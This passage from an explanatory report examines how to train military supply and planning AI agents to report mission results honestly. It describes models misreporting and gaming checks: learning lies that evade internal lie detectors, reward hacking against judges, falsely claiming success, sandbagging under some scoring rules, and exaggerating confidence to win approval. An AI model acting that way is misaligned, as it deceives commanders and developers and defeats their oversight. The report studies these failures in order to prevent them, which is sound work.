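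A developer who has to rely on the agent's sensors could reduce the risk by sending the recordings to the auditors before the agent can edit or discard them. The auditors could also choose where the drone points its camera after a strike. Neither step would reveal what happened outside the camera's view.

### Lie detectors as part of the reward

Since outside evidence is expensive, a developer might try to detect false reports by examining the model itself. A common type of lie detector is a small classifier that estimates from a language model's internal activity whether a response is deceptive. However, a model trained against the detector may learn to lie in ways the detector misses.

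Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when this happens. They built about 65,000 examples in which a user asks about something in the model's instructions, with one truthful answer and one that contradicts those instructions. A simulated cheap reviewer preferred the lie unless the lie detector flagged it, in which case a simulated expert reviewed the answer. They set the reviewers' preferences by valuing an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, then trained models on those preferences. The detector affected only the preference labels and did not score the model directly during reinforcement learning.

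The table shows three of the resulting models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs, while GRPO trains it on its own attempts.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With the 57% detector, an average lie would be worth 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29, well below the 1 for telling the truth. The model still learned to lie because it found the kinds of lies that the detector missed, and almost all of its answers scored below the detector's threshold. A developer calculating whether lying earns more reward than honesty therefore needs to use the detection rate after training, which may be far lower than the rate before it.

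Three conditions favored honesty:

- **A detector that misses few lies.** GRPO models became overwhelmingly deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend a rate above 90%.
- **A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. A strong enough penalty brought lying close to zero.
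- **Little opportunity to explore.** DPO models lied in less than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates, probably because they could not try many versions of a lie and learn which ones escaped.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the main result on much larger models, with up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. Cundy and Gleave also worked on this study, so it is not an independent replication, and the largest model had only one run. Replacing the expert reviewers with a low reward for every flagged answer did not significantly increase deception.

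The detector worked less well on unfamiliar text. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on answers written by other models and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at its most sensitive settings. A detector trained on office conversations could make similar errors on strike reports or maintenance records. If every flag lowered the reward, training would penalize honest reports with unusual wording as well as lies.

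Wong and colleagues got worse results when they used detectors as direct penalties during reinforcement learning. With simple versions, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Models first exploited cases the internal detector already missed, then changed their internal activity so that the detector missed more. Language models that judged only the text were also vulnerable. As one judge lost accuracy during training, so did three others the model had never trained against, which suggests that a second judge may not provide much independent protection.

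When a model was rewarded for adding facts to short biographies, a stronger judge with a stricter threshold, combined with easier examples, stopped the increase in invented facts. On the programming problems, discarding attempts flagged by the internal detectors, instead of penalizing them, prevented the change in the model's internal activity, although some hacking continued. Wong and colleagues still found no method that removed reward hacking completely without some loss of performance.

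A lie detector could also miss misreports that involve no intent to deceive, such as "resupply complete" written out of habit. FaithDetector might catch that claim, but not a false receipt that the agent's records support. Developers could use detectors more safely by letting them help choose which reports people audit, and by keeping at least one detector out of training entirely. If that detector's flags stopped matching the audit findings, the developer would have a warning that the agent might be learning to evade the others.

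## Rewarding accurate reports separately from mission results

Audits make false claims of success less rewarding. A developer can also reward an accurate account of failure directly by scoring the mission and the report separately. An agent whose convoy turned back would then lose credit for the mission but could still earn full credit for the report. In experiments with question-answering models and small text-game agents, rewards for accurate confidence brought stated confidence much closer to actual success rates, usually with little loss of performance. No public experiment has tested such rewards on a defense agent. The incentive to report accurately also weakens if the report helps the agent win approval for its plans.

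### Two scores for one run

In the half-failed resupply run, two of the four positions received supplies, so the mission score could be 0.5 whatever the agent writes, and the report score has to separate good accounts from bad ones. Yang and colleagues, who call for separate scores, suggest testing a scoring method on an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged account of the same work. They include the over-hedged account because a method that only penalizes false claims rewards agents for leaving things out.

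The table applies two simple scoring methods to the resupply run. The first deducts a point for each position if the report makes a false or unsupported claim about it. The second also adds a point for each position if the report makes a specific, supported statement about it. Both average the points over the four positions.

| Report | Mission score | Penalties only | Penalties and credit |
|---|---|---|---|
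| "All four positions have their supplies" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "Two delivered, one turned back, one unconfirmed" | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| "Some deliveries may not have arrived" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With penalties alone, the vague report scores as high as the faithful one. Adding credit for supported statements gives the faithful report the highest score of the three.

How the developer combines the two scores also matters. In the earlier group of eight, each attempt could receive a mission score from the simulator's records and a report score of 1 for an accurate report or 0 for a false one.

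| Attempts | Result and report | Advantage from mission score | Advantage from report score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Delivered, reported success | +0.75 | +0.25 | +1 |
| 2 | Failed, reported success | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 4 | Failed, reported failure | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

If the developer applies the sum of the scores to the whole attempt, training discourages the false claims but has no effect on the honest failure reports. If each score affects only the text it grades, training discourages the failed route planning and reinforces the honest report. The training software then has to identify where the report begins, which is easy when the report is the agent's final answer.

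Even a separate score can reinforce honest failure reports only if the agent sometimes writes them. The layout of the answer may help it do so. In the arithmetic puzzles of Feng and colleagues, models nearly always reached a point where an admission could begin, but they varied widely in whether they then admitted failure. Inserting the paragraph break that came before reports in the models' training examples made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a statement that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make them more consistent still. A form with its own field for failed or unconfirmed deliveries might help a defense agent in the same way, though reporting broke down at different points in different tasks.

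The reward for an honest answer also has to be the right size. One of Bottman and Oblomkov's solutions was to reward only answers that came with valid evidence. On logic puzzles where the model could prove either answer, this kept models 90% to 99.5% honest throughout training. A developer could similarly require a supply agent to cite a receipt for each delivery and a driver's message or tracker record for each failure.

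Some claims of success have no such proof, and a developer may have to give them some reward anyway. Bottman and Oblomkov found that it can help to reward honest answers generously at first and reduce the reward once the model has become better at supporting them. On their harder logic puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When they trained the same model with the lower reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and had recovered to at most 47% after 160 steps.

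### A second report graded only for honesty

OpenAI has tested a form of separate scoring in which the model writes a second report, called a "confession," after it finishes a task. According to *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the confession lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps its task reward even if it admits to cheating.

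Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn this reward, even when the model can sometimes fool the judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader earns more reward on average. If the model does this, its confession can point to the exact trick it used, which a judge can easily verify. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, honesty earns more as long as the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time.

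One experiment used a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence even when the sentence had a different number of words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

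In other tests, training made models more likely to say outright that they had failed an objective because of their own bad behavior, rather than express doubt about whether it had happened. The results varied, and confessions seemed to get worse in a test of deliberate underperformance. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit why.

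Models were more likely to leave out a failure when they had been confused than when they had cheated on purpose. A supply agent misled by a receipt filed against the wrong truck would have nothing to confess. Because the model keeps the reward for cheating, training may also continue to reinforce a false "resupply complete" in the main report while it reinforces the admission in the second, so staff would have to read both.

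### Scoring stated confidence

An agent often can't know whether a mission succeeded or will succeed. If it has good reason to put the chance at 60%, a useful report would state that figure. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities so that an agent's expected score is highest when it states the probability it believes.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added such a rule to reinforcement learning. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), trains a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

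reward = *s* − (*q* − *s*)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. The next table shows the reward for an agent with a 60% chance of success.

| Stated confidence | Reward after success | Reward after failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.2375 |

A plain success reward would average 0.6 in all three rows, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one statement over another. With RLCR, the agent gets the highest average reward by stating 0.60.

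If the agent states a chance of success *q* and the true chance is *p*, its average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero when the agent states the true chance, leaving *p*². This grows with the chance of success, so the agent also has a reason to do the mission well.

### Why failing on purpose must not pay

The success term removes the incentive to fail on purpose. Suppose a developer rewarded only accurate confidence, deducting (*q* − *s*)² regardless of how often the agent succeeded. An agent that had a 60% chance of success and said so would lose 0.24 on average, while one that failed on purpose and stated a confidence of 0 would lose nothing. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods with rewards of this type could lead larger models to give deliberately wrong answers. In RLCR, deliberate failure earns 0, while an honest attempt earns 0.36 on average.

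This protection depends on the score having a limited range. The squared-error score never deducts more than 1. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, deducts −ln *q* after a success and −ln(1 − *q*) after a failure, so the deduction for a confident mistake has no upper limit. If a success is worth 1, the agent with a 60% chance of success would face an average deduction of 0.67 even when it states 0.60 honestly. Its average reward would be −0.07, and it would do better to fail on purpose and state 0. A larger reward for success would fix this case, but with any fixed reward, deliberate failure would still score higher on sufficiently difficult missions.

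The weights matter with the squared-error score too. A developer who cares most about honest reports might halve the reward for success and leave the accuracy score unchanged. An honest agent would then earn *p*(*p* − 0.5) on average, which is negative whenever *p*, the chance of success, is below 50%. The agent would earn more by sabotaging all such missions and correctly predicting failure.

### Results on questions and mathematics

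Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

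| Training | Accuracy, trained question type | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the type of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. In a separate mathematics experiment, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less, lowering the error on the first set of questions from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR's combination of a correctness reward and a squared-error score.

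The error on unfamiliar tests was half that of the model trained only for correct answers, but still 0.21. A defense agent that learned to state its confidence accurately in exercises could therefore be far off in a real campaign. The trained models also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped fund the work, but none of the tests involved military tasks.

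### Agents that predict their own failure

Answering a question takes one step, but a defense agent may take dozens before anyone knows the result. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents in text games and a simulated online shop to state, at every step, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The agents attempted each task several times, and training used a proper scoring rule to compare the confidence stated at each step with the outcome of that attempt.

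In the main live experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model performed household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. The table compares the untrained model with models trained on four versions of the reward.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Average stated confidence | 47.5% | 8.2% to 16.3% |
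| Success rate among the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |

Much of the drop in calibration error came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because the failed attempts ran longer. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have almost no calibration error, but its reports would not help anyone tell a good attempt from a bad one. The last row of the table is better evidence that the agent learned something useful, and a control version trained only to use the right format showed no such gain.

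Hathidara then found that the agents had become better at recognizing, from the first step, which tasks they would probably fail, but not clearly better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In TextWorld, a second game, that ability improved early in the attempt, but the gain disappeared over the full episode. Each version of the reward had only one training run, so differences between the versions may be due to chance.

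If defense agents learned the same thing, a supply agent could warn that convoys sent through a certain valley usually fail, and a commander could send those plans to an experienced officer. The agent might still be unable to tell which of three convoys in the valley got through. It has to answer that question when it reports after the mission, although by then it can also use receipts and messages that did not exist at the start.

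### Reports that earn reward twice

The calculations so far assume that the agent gains nothing from reporting a high number except its accuracy score. That assumption fails if a favorable report brings any other benefit. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from a cooking game. Models rated the usefulness of their own actions, and training rewarded favorable ratings. In 81% of cases, the models approved of checking the items they were carrying, and a trained agent spent 24% of its actions on these checks.

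Yao and colleagues corrected for this with an extra reward for self-ratings that matched the game's own score. For one model, the average success rate on test tasks in three environments rose from 27.4% to 30.5%. However, the agent still earned reward for rating itself highly, as well as for rating itself accurately.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study what happens when an agent's stated confidence both earns an accuracy score and determines whether someone approves its plan. Suppose a commander gains 3 from an approved mission that succeeds, loses 7 from one that fails, and gets 0 from holding back, so approval breaks even at a 70% chance of success. The agent's report earns a squared-error score, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent in the same units.

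If the commander approves every plan with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, an agent with a true chance of 0.55 can report 0.7. The exaggeration costs it 0.15² = 0.0225 on average and wins a prize of 0.04. The commander should instead set the cutoff where an agent at the break-even point would gain nothing by exaggerating:

cutoff = 0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9.

| True chance of success | Report with a 0.7 cutoff | Report with a 0.9 cutoff |
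|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45, rejected | 0.45, rejected |
| 0.55 | 0.70, approved by mistake | 0.55, rejected |
| 0.72 | 0.72, approved | 0.90, approved |
| 0.95 | 0.95, approved | 0.95, approved |

With the higher cutoff, the commander approves exactly the missions worth approving. An agent gains from reporting 0.9 only if its chance of success is above 0.7, and it is indifferent at exactly 0.7. The commander needs to know only the break-even point and the size of the prize, not how many missions are good or bad.

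Anyone else who reads the 0.9 as a probability will be misled. Suppose a medical planner is preparing for 100 missions, each with a stated confidence of 0.9 but a true chance of success of 0.72. The planner would prepare for ten failures, and about 28 would occur. A database of these reports would also be poor training material for other agents, because it would record the exaggerated figures as honest estimates.

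The cutoff also fails if the commander misjudges the prize. If approval is worth 0.09 to the agent, agents with a true chance above 0.6 will report 0.9 and be approved. If the prize is above 0.09, no simple cutoff can work, because even agents below the break-even point would gain by claiming certainty. The prize depends on how the vendor trained the model, which a military buyer may not know.

Mission outcomes would eventually reveal the exaggeration, but small exaggerations take a long time to detect. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, the number of missions needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration's size, so detecting one half as large takes about four times as many missions. A staff that runs a few dozen comparable missions a year might never notice a modest exaggeration.

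These results apply to an agent that always chooses the report with the highest reward, which a language model may not do. A companion paper, *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on three families of open models by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest combined reward. The chosen responses exaggerated confidence, as the theory predicted. Selecting among responses is a weaker test than training a model on the reward, but it shows that such a reward can favor exaggeration even if the model doesn't plan it.

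### Taking the prize away

If approval doesn't depend on the agent's report, the agent has no reason to exaggerate, but the commander can't use the report to decide what to approve. Lovén and Tarkoma show that when an approval rule based on the report is the commander's only tool, any rule that separates good missions from bad ones gives some agents a reason to misstate their chances of success.

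During training, a developer can have one grader score the mission from the simulator's records, without seeing the agent's report, and a separate judge score the report against the same records. If the agent's reward never depends on approval, training gives it no incentive to misreport to win approval. A commander could still use the reports to make decisions after training, because those decisions wouldn't change the model. The incentive would return if the developer used approvals as a reward in later training, or kept whichever version won the most approvals.

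Another option is to cancel the prize. Lovén and Tarkoma show that a charge equal to the value of approval makes truthful reporting optimal again. In the example, the developer would subtract 0.04 from the agent's reward whenever it won approval, and the commander could return to a cutoff of 0.7. The developer would need to estimate the prize accurately, including any other benefits approval brings, such as access to more missions on which the agent can earn reward.

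Lovén and colleagues also identify separating roles as a way to avoid the problem. A headquarters might have one agent plan missions and another estimate their chances of success, rewarding the second only for accuracy. The planning agent could still influence the estimate by writing a persuasive plan or leaving out evidence, so the estimating agent would need its own access to the records.

Separate scoring might also teach the agent to be honest only where it expects a score, a risk Højmark and colleagues warn about in strongly reward-seeking models. A defense agent could then fill in a scored report accurately but overstate its results in an informal message to a staff officer. A developer could check for this by comparing the agent's scored reports with its informal messages about the same missions.

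### Teaching honesty without a mission reward

A developer could teach a model to be honest in general instead of designing a reward for each report. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Daniel Tan fine-tuned models to admit factual mistakes when asked. The training carried over to tasks in which models pursued a hidden goal, and the fine-tuned models were much more likely to admit the goal when questioned afterward. Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared ways of making deliberately dishonest models more truthful. General honesty training was among the most effective but did not stop the lying entirely.

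In both studies, researchers questioned the models directly. A brigade staff reading a routine supply summary may never ask whether the agent left anything out, so a model that confesses when asked might still omit a failed delivery from its report. A simple precaution would be for the staff to ask about omissions in every report.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried teaching older Claude models the reasons behind good behavior. Training the models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced their own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Likewise, training a defense agent only on sample delivery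 reports might make its delivery reports honest without making its damage assessments much more honest.

Anthropic has since become more cautious about how broadly such training works. In a December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Military planning differs from ethical advice in vocabulary, tools and pressures, so the success reported in *Teaching Claude Why* is weak evidence that similar training would work for military planning.

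Later reinforcement learning can also undo honesty training, as it did in some of the arithmetic-puzzle runs. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 7-billion-parameter models, the trained models falsely claimed success in 2% to 59% of their failures, depending on the run. Honesty training is therefore safest as the last step, or alongside a report score that stays in place while the agent learns to complete missions.

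### True outcomes for at least some missions

All the accuracy scores in this section depend on knowing what happened. For example, calculating the squared error (*q* − *s*)² requires first establishing whether the mission succeeded.

If an unreliable grader determines the recorded outcomes, a proper scoring rule trains the agent to predict the grader's verdicts. Suppose a mission has a 60% chance of success, and the grader marks every success and half of the failures as successes. The grader will then record a success 80% of the time, so the agent earns the highest accuracy score by stating 0.80. Its confidence would look calibrated in every test that uses the same grader.

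Checking the true outcomes of only a random fifth of missions would be enough to keep honesty the best policy, because each report would have the same chance of an accurate score. But if the choice of missions to audit depends on the stated confidence, the developer has to correct for it. For example, if auditors check only reports with a confidence of at least 0.5, and unchecked reports receive no deduction, an agent with a 60% chance of success can avoid every deduction by stating 0.49.

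A developer who trains the agent on general principles or existing examples of honest reports doesn't have to score each new mission. Someone still has to know whether the example reports are true, and the developer needs some missions with known outcomes to check whether the agent's reports have become more accurate.
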